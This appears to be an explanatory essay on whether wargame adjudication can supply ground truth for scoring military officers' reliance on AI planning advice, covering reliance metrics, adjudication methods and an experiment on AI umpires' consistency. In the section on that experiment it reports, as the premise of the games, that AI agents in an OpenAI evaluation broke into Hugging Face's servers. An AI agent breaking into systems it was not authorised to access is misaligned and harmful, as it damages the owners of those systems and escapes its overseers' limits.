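# Can wargame results serve as the standard for scoring reliance on AI advice?

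## What must an outcome provide before it can score someone's reliance on AI?

The officers on a military staff gather information for a commander, work out possible plans and compare them. According to War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff*, armies divide this work among sections because no commander can absorb all the information from a battle. AI decision support software does some of this work. It takes in reports, maps and unit data and returns an assessment or a recommended plan, which a person then adopts, changes or rejects.

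Such software has reached working headquarters. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which scans intelligence and operational systems and turns the results into options for commanders within seconds. In July the US Army tried out COA-GPT, an experimental system for generating and comparing plans, at a large exercise in California (*Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, from DVIDS, the US military's own media service). ChatGPT Mil became available in August for work with controlled unclassified information (Oliverio, 2026, *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform*).

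AI advice is often good, but not always. In a 2025 Air Force experiment, the best AI tool reached 97% viability in under a minute, while human planners took about 19 minutes and reached 48%, according to Nellis Air Force Base. The tool's vendor had cleaned up the data beforehand, according to War on the Rocks. In another experiment in the series, AI drew up attack plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but some of the plans would not have worked, Breaking Defense (2025) reported. It is therefore worth training officers to tell good plans from bad ones, because they would lose good plans by overriding everything and pass on bad ones by accepting everything.

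### The reliance decision

For example, a brigade of a few thousand soldiers in an exercise might have to cross a river at one of two usable sites, one to the north and one to the south. A language-model assistant reads the terrain data and intelligence reports and recommends the northern site. The officer in charge of the plan either accepts the recommendation or overrides it and sends the brigade south. No real crossing will test the choice, so an umpire rules on how it went.

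The officer's choice to accept or override one piece of AI advice is a reliance decision. Whether it was good depends on which site was really better, so there are four cases.

| The advice to cross in the north was | The officer | Case |
|---|---|---|
| right | accepts it | appropriate reliance |
| right | overrides it | under-reliance |
| wrong | accepts it | over-reliance |
| wrong | overrides it | appropriate reliance |

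Appropriate reliance therefore means accepting correct advice and overriding wrong advice. A trainer scores the decision against the ground truth, the known answer, which here is the site that was truly better.

Researchers have not settled on one way of measuring this. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten only compare the advice with the final decision, much as the table does. Another ten use a finer method that Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, and the last two look at whether the AI's influence is helpful or harmful. The finer method addresses cases where the person may have agreed with the advice before seeing it. If the officer had already picked the northern site before the assistant recommended it, the officer "accepts" the advice but may not have relied on it. As *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025)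 notes, nobody can infer reliance when the first decision and the advice agree. So in 20 of the 22 experiments, people decide once alone, then see the advice, then decide again.

Two shares come out of this procedure. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives both definitions, which in terms of the river are:

- Relative AI reliance: of all crossings where the officer first chose the wrong site and the assistant recommended the right one, the share where the officer switched to the right one.
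- Relative self-reliance: of all crossings where the officer first chose the right site and the assistant recommended the wrong one, the share where the officer held firm.

An invented example shows why the split matters. An officer works through 40 crossings, and the assistant is right on 30 of them. On 24 crossings the officer's first choice matches the advice (both are right on 18 and wrong on 6), and the officer sticks to it. That leaves 12 crossings where only the assistant was right at first and 4 where only the officer was. The officer switches to the advice on 9 of the 12 and holds firm on 1 of the 4. Counted by the table, 28 of the 40 reliance decisions were appropriate, or 70%. Relative AI reliance is 75%, but relative self-reliance is only 25%. The 25% is based on just four crossings, and it would be zero if the umpire had ruled the other way on the one where the officer held firm.

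Real experiments also show that a total score can rise without clear improvement in each of its parts. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that chance could easily produce. A training course that tracked only the total would have recorded progress, even though there was no evidence that anyone had got better at catching errors.

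Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, think the usual definition runs two failings together. An officer may accept the assistant's advice too often or too seldom. Or the officer may accept it about as often as is sensible, but on the wrong crossings. They define the level of reliance as

γ = Pr[a = y^AI | y^AI ≠ y^H],

where a is the final choice, y^AI the AI's recommendation and y^H the person's own. This is the probability of going with the AI when the two differ. They then compare three average payoffs: B, which the person actually achieves; R, which an ideal decision-maker with the same information would achieve; and R^m, which an ideal decision-maker would achieve if held to the person's own level of reliance. The loss from relying too much or too little is R − R^m, and the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad is R^m −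 B. (They divide both by the most that a perfect choice between person and AI could gain over always following the better of the two.) I would expect the two losses to call for different training.

All of these measures need the ground truth. Experimenters usually have it, because they know whether, say, a product review is genuine. Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers have mostly studied the measures on classification tasks with a fixed answer and a yes-or-no choice about the advice, and that 20 of the 22 experiments used novices. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that open-ended work with language models rarely has a fixed answer, and that a model's output may be partly right. In planning a river crossing, for example, an assistant could pick the better site but get the timing wrong. Applying the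 measures to such a decision goes beyond the evidence for them.

### Scored feedback

Scored feedback means telling trainees whether each of their reliance decisions was right, or how often they were right overall. The model case is weather forecasting, where someone who forecasts a 70% chance of rain for tomorrow finds out the next day whether it rained, and can try again the day after.

Any single outcome still depends partly on luck. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues against scoring reliance by results for this reason. A patient who went to the best doctor in the world, for example, did not choose badly just because the treatment failed. The paper instead calls reliance appropriate when the person defers to whichever of the two, human or AI, can be expected to do better. If an AI is right 99.999% of the time and the human 60%, an unsure human should follow the AI, even on the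 rare occasion when it turns out to be wrong. This seems correct as a definition, but applying it still requires ground truth, because someone has to check many of the AI's past recommendations before anyone can know what to expect of it.

Forecasters account for luck by judging many forecasts together. One dry day does not refute a 70% forecast of rain, but over several hundred such forecasts, it should rain on about 70% of the days. If it rains on only half of them, the forecaster has been overconfident.

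### What the outcome has to provide

The weather gives the forecaster four things, and a wargame could fail to supply any of them.

1. The outcome must be correct often enough. A rain gauge is almost always right about whether it rained. An umpire may rule that the northern crossing failed when a real one would have succeeded, and an officer who gets a bad mark for a sound decision learns the wrong lesson. The share of items on which the ruling differs from the true answer is the ruling error rate. At 50%, on a question with two equally likely answers, an umpire whose errors follow no pattern is no better than a coin. Anything well short of that but still sometimes wrong or open to dispute is weak ground truth: it carries information, and it is not the answer itself.

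2. The outcome must be independent of the trainee and of the AI adviser. Forecasts have no effect on rain. In a wargame, a persuasive officer may talk the umpire round. Dependence on the adviser is worse, because it pushes the score in one direction. Suppose the assistant and the umpire draw on the same model or the same doctrine, and both overlook that spring floods have softened the northern bank. This is a shared error, and the officer who spots the mud and goes south loses marks for it. The set-up is not far-fetched. DVIDS's *More than a buzzword* describes a one-day wargame at the US Army's Command and General Staff College in which 32 students fed their plans to an AI agent and the agent returned the results. Had the same agent also recommended the plans, its results would have been a poor test of its advice.

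3. The outcome must show what the rejected option would have done. One day's rain settles both whether it was right to take an umbrella and whether it would have been right to leave it at home. A ruling that the northern crossing failed does not settle whether the southern one would have gone worse, in which case the advice was right after all. In the framework of Guo and colleagues the score for following the AI and the score for following one's own judgment both come from the same true answer, so a researcher who knows that answer can fill in the payoff of the road not taken. An umpire who rules only on the site that the officer chose supplies one payoff out of two.

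4. There must be enough outcomes. Someone who tosses a coin on ten two-way decisions will get seven or more right about 17% of the time. The staff-college wargame managed nine turns in a day, which DVIDS compares with about two for dice-driven games. But if each turn brought one piece of advice and the adviser were wrong one time in five, nine turns would contain about two pieces of wrong advice, and fewer still on which the officer had started out with a different view. Nor are the turns of a game separate trials, since where the brigade crosses on one turn shapes what it faces on the next. Advice itself is cheap. In one Air Force experiment two vendors each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*. What is scarce is trustworthy answers about which of them were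 right.

### A repeatable result can still be wrong

A result can come out the same every time and still be wrong, as when a bathroom scale always reads three kilos too heavy.

Repeat disagreement, the share of rulings that change when the same umpire rules on the same moves again, sets a minimum for the error rate but no maximum. If an umpire rules twice on which of two sites is better for the same crossing and picks a different site the second time, at least one of the rulings is wrong. An umpire who reverses a tenth of such rulings on a second pass was therefore wrong in at least one ruling in twenty, counting both passes. But an umpire who never reverses a ruling may be wrong in any number of them.

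Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, keep the two properties apart in a neighbouring problem, namely what can justify acting on a language model's recommendation when nobody knows the right answer. They put a recommendation through four tests of increasing severity:

- Does the model give it again when someone repeats the question?
- Does it survive changes that should make no difference, such as listing the options in another order?
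- Does it hold in more specific versions of the situation?
- Does it hold in broader or related situations?

Recommendations that passed more of the tests also tended to win more agreement among independent human judges. Similar tests could be useful for an umpire's rulings, though Vardi and Sedoc tried them on models' recommendations, not on wargames. They say explicitly that their tests measure how widely a recommendation is supported, not whether it is correct.

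How much this matters depends on the question the umpire has to answer. *In Search of Verifiability* recounts that psychologists who study group decisions distinguish tasks with a demonstrably correct answer from judgment tasks, which have none. A river crossing involves both. An engineer can show whether the brigade's bridging equipment spans the river at the northern site, but nobody can show in the same way whether the enemy commander would have sent his reserves there. The 97% viability figure from Nellis mostly concerns the first kind of task. War on the Rocks explains viability as whether a plan could work given limits such as fuel and the make-up of the force, so a viable plan can still be worse than the alternative.

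### Four formats

A wargame is an exercise in which people play commanders or staffs in an imagined conflict, make decisions, and then face the consequences. Adjudication is the process of deciding what their moves achieve, by rules, judgment or both. The umpire is the person, panel or AI system that does it. The river crossing could appear in any of four formats.

- In a matrix game, players argue for what their actions achieve, and the umpire turns the arguments into a ruling, often with odds and dice.
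- In a seminar game, participants discuss the scenario under a facilitator, and either they agree on the result or the facilitator declares it.
- In a computer-adjudicated game, a simulation calculates some or all of the results.
- In a fixed-answer scenario, the designers write down the correct answers before anyone plays, so the better crossing site is on file before the officer sees the map.

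## How is the result of a wargame decided?

In every format except the fixed-answer scenario, the officer first sends the brigade north or south, and a person or a set of rules then determines the result. Armies have done this for about two hundred years without settling on one method.

### From tables to judgment

The Prussian Kriegsspiel (German for "war game") of the 1820s had written rules, including a table that gave the effect of cannon fire on a line of infantry. Accounts differ on how much the rules left to chance. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, a preprint that applies wargaming practice to AI evaluation, describes a game of tables and dice. Turnitsa (2016), in *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery*, writes that the original tables involved no dice and gave expected casualties, such as those from musket fire at a certain range over a certain time. He illustrates the expected-value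 method with a naval gun that fires 100 rounds, each with a 25% chance of hitting. The umpire records 25 hits. Dice would also give 25 hits on average, but 20 or 30 would not be unusual.

Either way, the rules decided the result. According to OpAnalytics' *Adjudication*, background notes for a 2020 wargaming course in Australia, the rulebook grew more complex during the nineteenth century and came to cover logistics and many special circumstances. Hanley (2017), in *Changing DoD's Analysis Paradigm*, recounts that the major powers gave wargaming some of the credit for Prussia's victories in the wars of 1866 and 1870. As wargaming spread, they increasingly let the game director's judgment decide some or all of the results.

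Epstein attributes the change to speed, because by the 1870s many umpires found the rules too slow for real operations. Another reason was probably that a table only helps with situations its author thought of. The new method became known as free Kriegsspiel. In a definition that OpAnalytics takes from the *Wargame Developments Handbook*, each side explains its plan to an umpire, who decides which one prevails by drawing on precedent, experience, debate and his own judgment. Umpires might still use tables to decide how far troops could march, but not who won the battle.

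Judgment brought its own biases, as Epstein notes, so rulebooks have remained in use alongside it.

### Rigid, semi-rigid and free

The U.S. Naval War College, in its *War Gamers' Handbook*, distinguishes three methods by how much freedom the umpire has.

- Rigid adjudication: predetermined rules settle every result, as in chess.
- Semi-rigid adjudication: the rules produce a result, and the lead umpire may modify or overrule it.
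- Free adjudication: the umpire decides by professional judgment, like a judge at an art show.

Suppose the rulebook lets a brigade cross any river where it outnumbers the defenders three to one, and the officer's brigade has that advantage. Under rigid adjudication, the brigade gets across. A semi-rigid umpire starts from the same result but may change it to a day's delay because it has rained for a week. A free umpire has no rule to start from and could reach either result or a different one.

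According to the handbook, rigid adjudication has less umpire bias, while free adjudication is more flexible and less complex. The advantage in speed has shifted toward rigid adjudication since the 1870s. Turnitsa considers a rigid system fast if it works well, because nobody has to analyse the situation, while free adjudication takes umpires a lot of time and work. Semi-rigid adjudication can be even slower, because umpires have to enter data into the system and then consider the output.

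Adjudication also differs in who takes part. In closed adjudication, the umpires work out the results without the players. In open adjudication, both sides are in the room, and the players determine the results in a process that resembles a facilitated discussion. This matters for scoring because an officer who decides to cross a river in an open game also helps decide the result of the crossing, and so helps set the standard for scoring that decision.

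### A matrix game, step by step

Chris Engle created the matrix game in the United States and published it in 1992. It has hardly any rules. Anyone who can say "This happens, for the following reasons" can play, according to *Kazhdyy Gorod*, an introductory matrix game.

1. The officer states an action and its result: the brigade crosses at the northern site by dawn. Reasons follow. The bridging equipment spans the river there, woods hide the approach, and the enemy's reserves are a day away. (Some organisers limit players to their three best reasons, to prevent waffling.)
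2. The other players argue against it. The floods have softened the bank, they say, and enemy drones will spot the bridging vehicles before dusk.
3. Someone converts the arguments into odds.
4. A die decides.
5. Everyone plays on from the result.

Step 3 involves most of the judgment. In the version OpAnalytics describes, the umpire listens and assigns the probabilities. Tom Mouat, a British officer who commands the Ministry of Defence's wargaming school at Shrivenham, lists five ways to settle an opposed argument, ranging from an umpire's decision to a method he calls estimative probability. Epstein reports that Mouat usually picks the estimative method for professional games and recommends it for high-level policy games and for analysis.

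In the estimative method, each participant privately chooses a card showing odds between 10% and 90%. Everyone reveals their card at the same moment, so a colonel's estimate cannot influence a captain's. In groups of fewer than about twenty, the organiser takes the median, which is the middle value once the cards are in order. The organiser also records the spread, because strong disagreement about the odds is itself a finding.

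Suppose seven people show 10%, 50%, 60%, 60%, 70%, 70% and 80% as the chance that the northern crossing succeeds. The median is 60% and the average is 57%. If the person who showed 10% had shown 50%, the average would rise to 63%, but the median would not change. The organiser rolls a ten-sided die, on which 1 to 6 means that the brigade gets across. The die lands on 8, so the crossing fails.

The officer could have been right to accept the assistant's advice to go north even if the crossing failed. Suppose that the group's 60% figure was exactly right, and that the southern site would have offered a 40% chance. Then the advice was right and the officer relied on it appropriately, but the crossing would still fail in four games out of ten. Rolling for the southern site as well would not help much. The pair of rolls would identify the better site only 36% of the time, when the northern crossing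 succeeded and the southern one failed. In 16% of cases only the southern crossing would succeed, and in the remaining 48% both would succeed or both would fail.

A trainer would do better to ignore the die and compare the two medians, 60% and 40%. But the group would then have to estimate odds for both sites, and in a matrix game players normally estimate odds only for the proposed action.

Players give their odds on private cards, which stops them from copying one another, but they do so after the arguments, so a persuasive officer can still sway the other players' odds. Jones (2025), in *Expressing Uncertainty*, points out that the probabilities in a matrix game also depend on how well players express their own uncertainty, or hide it. A player who bluffs confidently about the state of the northern bank may well raise the median.

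Players can't use Mouat's estimative cards to say they have no idea. His dice-free voting methods do allow a "not sure" vote, and he takes the number of these votes as a sign of how important and how divisive a result is. That number would be useful to anyone thinking of scoring a person on the result.

### A seminar game may not produce a result

If nobody has agreed on rules before a seminar game, the facilitator alone may decide what follows from the players' choices, as OpAnalytics explains. *Seminar Gaming* (Pace, 1991) gives a fuller account from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which used such games to study problems too complex for a formula or a simulation.

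The organisers first collect data, often from simulations, and compile a book of background material. Pace regards this preparation as crucial. The facilitator then presents the situation. In our example, the brigade starts bridging at the northern site at dusk, and the facilitator asks the participants who represent the enemy how they respond. They say they shell the site. An engineer objects that the guns are out of range until morning but worries about the mud. Someone from logistics offers metal trackway to cover the bank. After forty minutes the facilitator sums up by saying that the northern crossing works if the trackway arrives and the river stays below two metres, and that it delays the brigade by half a day.

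Nobody in that room ruled on whether the assistant was right. The summary is a conditional statement about one site and the delay involved. To score the officer, a trainer would have to decide whether half a day's delay counts as success and whether crossing in the south would have taken longer.

This doesn't suggest that the game went badly, because Pace wants seminar games to identify the important issues, record the reasoning behind each conclusion, and find the thresholds at which a change in some quantity makes a real difference. The two-metre river is such a threshold. It could support a score if the scenario specified the depth of the water, but then the scenario would determine the answer, not the game. Less disciplined games may not achieve even these aims, since Pace warns that they easily turn into brainstorming sessions that never settle the critical questions.

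One advantage of seminar games for scoring reliance is that players can ask "what if" questions. After a ruling on the northern crossing, they can go back and talk through the southern one. But they can do this because everyone normally has all the information, including the enemy's. Pace concedes that this makes seminar games poorly suited to studying the psychology of decisions or the effects of limited information. Deciding whether to trust an assistant's advice is largely a matter of limited information, since an officer who can see the enemy's positions hardly needs an assistant to find the safer site.

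Part of the group's purpose may also be to reach agreement. Pace lists consensus-building among the purposes of seminar games and counts it as a success that one game helped build a consensus for an anti-satellite weapons programme. This may be a reasonable way to run a defence ministry, but a consensus reached this way is not an independent check on anyone's advice.

### Where judgment enters

Judgment enters a wargame at more points than the umpire's ruling, so a trainer can't deal with it just by choosing a good umpire. *Wargame Pathologies*, a study by the US research organisation CNA, divides a wargame into ten elements, including the scenario, the database, the models, the rules and the participants, and people make choices about nearly all of them. In the river example, someone's judgment could change the officer's score in at least six places.

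A designer first sets the scenario, including whether it has rained. The Naval War College's handbook says umpires may deliberately withhold some facts, such as the weather, from all the players. If a flood is one of those facts, an officer could lose marks for failing to guess it.

The data used in a wargame can also skew its result. Pace found that game materials often described some weapons and equipment more fully or more optimistically than others, which made them look better regardless of their real merits. The same could easily happen to two crossing sites if one has a three-page engineering report and the other has a line in a table. Even careful data can be circular if they draw on earlier games. *War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Naval War College's Halsey Alfa programme, which uses semi-rigid adjudication,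 takes its combat tables from real operations, exercises, weapons tests and intelligence, but also from its own previous student games.

Written rules leave less for the umpire to decide, but a designer has to write them. The designer might give a brigade a strength of 5 in attack and 4 in defence, and the result of a whole battle may depend on those numbers. OpAnalytics observes that such numbers shift some of the need for good judgment from the umpire to the designer.

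Umpires often have to rule quickly. Pete Pellegrino, who led adjudication in the college's war gaming department, told the 2022 forum that with two moves a day, his umpires get about two hours for each. In Global 14B, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move, and the umpires turned them into 214 items of feedback. If they had the usual two hours, they had ten or eleven seconds per order, including sorting, which can take a third of the time. There were also about three orders for each item of feedback. If the decision to cross in the north is one of three orders behind a single result, no one can tell from the result whether that decision was the one that worked.

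In *Adjudication*, a conference talk, Naval War College professor Downes-Martin (2011) explains that umpires in some games roll dice to select among the possible outcomes, while in others they choose the outcome themselves to confront players with the problems the game's sponsor wants to study. For example, if the second day of the exercise is about fighting on the far bank, the umpire has to let the brigade get across on the first. This is a sensible way to run an exercise, but a success awarded to keep the schedule is no evidence that the officer was right to take the advice.

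Finally, the players learn what happened, usually from a situation report that gives each side only the information its command would have. These reports tend to describe effects without judging them. An officer might read, for example, that the brigade crossed with 30 vehicles lost, but receive no score for that result. Turnitsa points out that an adjudication system typically gives losses and movements and leaves players or a referee to work out whether the plan is succeeding, and both sides may conclude that theirs is.

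### The umpire as the dominant player

Downes-Martin argues that in many games the umpire is a player, and the dominant one. He thinks this is a deeper problem than a few places where bias might enter.

People know a good deal about what can happen in small battles of attrition. Physics governs how far a shell flies and how fast a convoy moves, and there are statistics on how small units fight. The umpire uses this knowledge to work out the range of possible outcomes, then picks one or rolls dice to decide.

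No such knowledge exists for new kinds of conflict. Downes-Martin's example is an information war during a regional nuclear conflict, which he suggests has never happened. The umpires of such a game have to decide what could happen, then what did happen, and then what to tell each side. If they want to steer the players towards the sponsor's problem, they also have to forecast what the players will do next. They have no better grounds for any of this than the players do. Downes-Martin asks why the umpires' expert advisers shouldn't play the game themselves if they know more than the players.

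So the umpires make up the rules as they go along, and everyone else has to play in the game world that results. He adds that the umpires are unlikely to notice how little they know. The people invited to umpire are senior and experienced, and the psychological research he cites found that older and more experienced people tend to overestimate their control over events. It also found that people in the bottom quarter for competence tend to place themselves in the second-highest quarter.

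This last step is the weakest part of the argument. Downes-Martin offers no measurements of umpires, and he treats everyone as unskilled "by definition" at new problems. But few problems are entirely new. A war might be unprecedented, but the mud on a river bank still behaves as it does elsewhere, so an engineer who has bridged thirty rivers knows something about bridging another.

Defenders of expert umpires argue that somebody has to rule on the things that no table covers. Turnitsa considers the ability to make such rulings the main strength of free adjudication. Craig Koerner, who presented the Halsey programme at the 2022 forum, gave the example that a vulnerable unit may slip through unnoticed when a real headquarters is overwhelmed. He said that nobody really knows how often this happens and that it is incredibly hard to model. A rigid system would have to ignore the possibility or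 include a number that somebody had guessed.

Jeremy Sepinsky, a wargame designer at CNA, went further at the same forum, arguing that better combat models would not help much because a wargame's accuracy is limited mainly by people's inability to predict their own decisions. He would have experts debate the outcome in front of the players and agree on a plausible compromise. In his view, their conclusion deserves more confidence the more experts take part and the more they know.

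Pellegrino said that expert umpires follow internal rules, which each has built up from personal experience and which can vary dramatically. Much of that experience comes from peacetime, and he doubted that anyone could really tell him how to repel 20 bombers from the sea.

The defence seems right but incomplete. If nobody knows how an information war would unfold, a table about it contains a guess, just as an umpire's ruling would, but one made earlier and by someone else. Sepinsky's extra experts help if they make different mistakes, but they help less if they all learned the same doctrine at the same staff college. If the AI adviser also draws on that doctrine, the panel could unanimously endorse an error it shares with the adviser.

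But the defence does not show that a trainer can use the outcomes to score officers' reliance on advice. Participants in the forum agreed that adjudication should produce plausible outcomes that players can use to plan and make decisions, and that it should not try to predict. Plausible outcomes are enough for a game to continue, but marking an officer down for ignoring advice is justified only if the advice was right. In the situations that Downes-Martin describes, the mark would mostly reflect whether the officer and the umpire held the same beliefs.

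Downes-Martin's critique leaves some room for training. He exempts attrition warfare, and in the abstract of the version published in 2013 he aims the critique at games that explore situations, not games that educate officers about situations that are already well understood. A course on reliance could stick to well-understood questions, such as whether a particular bridge will span a particular gap, but it would then teach little about how far to trust an assistant's advice on what the enemy will do.

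Downes-Martin's remedy would make games even less suited to scoring. He would have analysts study the umpires the way they study the players, and would make beliefs the main output of the game, because he thinks people's beliefs are more stable than the decisions they make in play. The Naval War College tried part of this in a nuclear game in 2009. Analysts compared what each side meant its actions to signal with what the other side took them to mean. They did not study the umpires this way, although Downes-Martin thought the design could easily be extended to do so. Data of this kind can show why an officer trusted the assistant, but they don't include correct answers to score that trust against.

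### Contestable rulings

Some rulings are wrong, such as a ruling that 40 metres of bridging equipment cannot span a 35-metre river. On other questions, such as whether the enemy would have spotted the vehicles before dusk, two umpires might disagree and both could give reasonable arguments.

A contestable ruling is one that another competent umpire, using the same information, could reasonably have made differently. It may still be correct, but nobody can establish this by rechecking the facts of the game. In the matrix example, the 60% was contestable, since one of the seven participants would have said 10%. The roll of 8 was not contestable, because it required no judgment once the odds were fixed.

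A player's complaint does not make a ruling contestable either. Pellegrino told the forum that players are usually unhappy with the situation report and conclude that the umpires do not know what they are doing. Sometimes players react this way only because they can see so little of the situation. In slides on adjudication, Mouat (2025) warns against players who think a game was good because they won or bad because they lost.

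A contestable ruling can greatly affect the result of a wargame, as a case from the Cold War shows. The political scientist Reid Pauly studied the records of American political-military games from the period to find out when senior officials would use nuclear weapons, and found that they were very reluctant. In one of the few games where players decided to use them, the team playing the Soviet Union had submitted an order for a pre-emptive strike as a contingency plan. According to the summary of Pauly's talk by Burns and colleagues, the team never got the chance to give the order. The players said afterwards that they had been unable to think of anything else, and that with more time they might not have used the weapons.

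One participant in the 2022 forum suggested that the nuclear strike could have been a product of the way the game worked. In this view, the control team, who ran the game, should have asked the Soviet team whether they wanted their order carried out, because drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. But the players had put the order in writing, and a control team that asks "are you sure?" before every drastic move is influencing the players too. Another competent umpire could well have handled the order differently, and a researcher counting nuclear decisions would then have had one fewer in an already short list.

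When a ruling is disputed, one option is to replay the game from that point with a different result. OpAnalytics considers this appropriate in some cases, and it could help in scoring reliance by showing what would have happened if the brigade had gone south. But computer-supported games are often hard to reset, and the participants' time is usually fully booked. The players also remember the first run. Someone who got into trouble by being too aggressive may become cautious the second time, and an officer who has just watched the assistant's advice fail at the northern site now has information they didn't have when they first decided whether to trust it.

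## How often would another umpire rule differently?

To estimate how common contestable rulings are, someone could give the same moves to a second umpire who doesn't know how the first one ruled. The first umpire should also rule again, because some of the disagreement between two umpires arises from each umpire's own inconsistency from day to day. This repeat test works better with an AI umpire than with a person, because a person remembers the first ruling and an AI doesn't unless someone supplies it.

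The best evidence is about AI umpires and comes from an October 2026 preprint by Epstein, who works at Monash University and founded a wargaming consultancy, the Long Game Project. He had AI umpires rule again on 378 actions from nine games, using several methods and keeping every dice roll the same. AI umpires are also relevant because the staff-college wargame described earlier used one.

### The same action on the same roll

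The nine games resemble matrix games but concern a break-in rather than a battle. In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In each game, seven roles, including the lab, the investigators and a regulator, deal with the aftermath over six one-month turns, taking 42 actions in total. The games use three standards of evidence, with three sets of dice rolls for each.

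A script supplies the players' actions. Each action comes with a claimed chance of success, arguments for and against, and the effects it will have if it succeeds. The umpire sets a difficulty and a modifier, and the action succeeds if the roll of a 20-sided die plus the modifier reaches the difficulty.

Epstein compared four methods:

- Rigid: a formula sets both numbers. The player's claimed chance determines the difficulty, and the modifier is the number of arguments for the action minus the number against, up to three either way. (The players' resources can also change the modifier.)
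- Semi-rigid: an AI umpire starts from the formula's numbers and may adjust them within limits, giving its reasons.
- Free: an AI umpire sets both numbers itself and treats the player's claimed chance as just one more claim.
- Panel: four AI umpires rule separately under the free method, and the median of their odds decides. This follows Mouat's estimative method, except that in Mouat's version the participants do the estimating.

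In one of the preprint's examples, a player claims that an action has a 60% chance of working, and the die lands on 10. The formula gives a difficulty of 9 and a modifier of 2, so the action succeeds with a total of 12. Under the free method, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro sets a difficulty of 12 and no modifier for the same action, so the same roll fails.

The formula lets this action succeed on a roll of 7 or more, a 70% chance. Gemini's ruling requires 12 or more, a 45% chance. The two rulings give different results only on rolls of 7 to 11, or five of the 20 faces. In general, the chance that two rulings give different results on a random roll equals the difference between their probabilities of success, here 25 percentage points. If the die had landed on 15, the action would have succeeded under both rulings, and the experiment would have counted the umpires as agreeing.

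Epstein did not let the game change course when a ruling changed. Players in a different situation would make different moves, and nobody could then trace a difference on turn five to a particular ruling on turn two. The experiment therefore measures how often rulings change, but not how different a whole game would have been.

### The same umpire, six weeks later

Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5 each ruled on the actions twice under both the semi-rigid and free methods, about six weeks apart. The table shows the share of actions whose result changed.

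| Comparison | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 against itself | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro against itself | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Opus 5 against Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7% | 17.5% |
| What repeat disagreement alone would produce between the two | 4.4% | 14.7% |

Repeat disagreement was much higher under the free method. Opus changed more results under it in all nine games, while Gemini did so in six and tied in the other three. Epstein points out that this direction was predictable, because an umpire who starts from a formula should vary less than one who starts from nothing. The experiment adds the size of the difference, which was 13 points for Opus and about 7 for Gemini.

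Among the semi-rigid umpires, Opus was more consistent than Gemini, even though Opus kept the formula's difficulty on only 16.4% of its rulings and Gemini kept it on 92.9%. Copying the formula therefore does not by itself explain why these umpires were stable. The rigid method needs no second run to check its consistency, because a formula always returns the same numbers, even if they are bad.

The last row of the table helps interpret the swap between AI umpires, because two umpires with identical views would still disagree at times if each was somewhat erratic. Epstein estimates this background level by averaging how often each umpire disagrees with itself on repeat rulings. Disagreement between Opus and Gemini exceeded that level by 3.3 points under the semi-rigid method and 2.8 points under the free method. Both gaps are uncertain because there were only nine games, and neither can be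 distinguished from zero under the stricter of his two statistical checks.

Under free adjudication, two of these AI umpires would give different results on more than one action in six. Most of those differences would also appear if the same umpire ruled twice. A trainer who wants consistency would gain more from giving the model some rules to start from than from looking for a better model.

A trainer who compares the odds for the two crossing sites, as suggested earlier, avoids the luck of the dice but still depends on the choice of umpire. Under the free method, changing the umpire moved an action's odds by about 20 percentage points on average, as much as the gap between the northern site at 60% and the southern site at 40%. The northern site would still have the better odds if the second umpire shifted both sites' odds equally. However, the two umpires' average odds differed by only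 about 10 points, so at least half of the movement varied from one action to the next.

The odds also depended little on the action. When Epstein pooled the semi-rigid and free rulings of both models, differences between actions accounted for 34% of the variation in the odds. Odds drawn at random would have given roughly 25%, because there were only four rulings per action.

In this experiment, umpires using the semi-rigid method became more consistent partly by giving more weight to the player's confidence. The formula that anchors the method starts from the player's own claim, so a player who claims 90% instead of 60% faces a difficulty of 3 instead of 9. Gemini's semi-rigid difficulties followed the claims closely, with a correlation of −0.93 (at −1, the claim would fully determine the difficulty). Under the free method, the correlations ranged from −0.14 to −0.41. A trainer would not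 want umpires to rely on the player's confidence, because an officer taken in by bad advice would also claim high odds for it. Epstein acknowledges that rigid adjudication at the Naval War College uses tables that do not depend on the player's claim. A trainer could use such tables as the anchor, but Epstein did not test this.

### Why the number of successes hardly moved

Of the 378 actions, 271 succeeded under the formula and 279 under the panel. From these totals alone, the two methods would seem nearly equivalent.

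The panel reversed 40 results, turning 24 failures into successes and 16 successes into failures. The net change was 8 results, which raised the success rate from 72% to 74%. If each action had been a different officer's river crossing, 40 officers would have received the opposite result.

The single umpires followed the same pattern. Under the free method, one set of rulings by Opus reversed 47 results, which left 9 more successes, while Gemini reversed 44, which left 20 fewer. The AI umpires' average odds of success ranged from 67% to 77%, close to the formula's 74%. They broadly agreed on how hard the game should be but not on which actions should succeed.

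Some of these reversals don't reflect a real disagreement between the umpire and the formula. For the two single umpires, Epstein attributes a little over half of the reversals to the umpire's own inconsistency. He did not run the panel a second time, so nobody knows how many of its 40 reversals would recur.

A stable average score over a whole course is weak evidence that the umpire is reliable. Two umpires may give a class nearly the same average but rule differently on individual decisions, so trainees who get feedback on each decision can learn quite different lessons depending on the umpire.

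### Results that depend on one ruling

Epstein checked whether four findings the consultancy had already published from these games would hold under a different umpire. One was that the next generation of AI agents took up their predecessors' work, which happened in six of the nine games. This outcome depends on whether a single named action succeeds. Only 15 rulings across the nine games were relevant to it, fewer than two per game on average, so reversing one ruling can be enough to reverse the outcome of a game.

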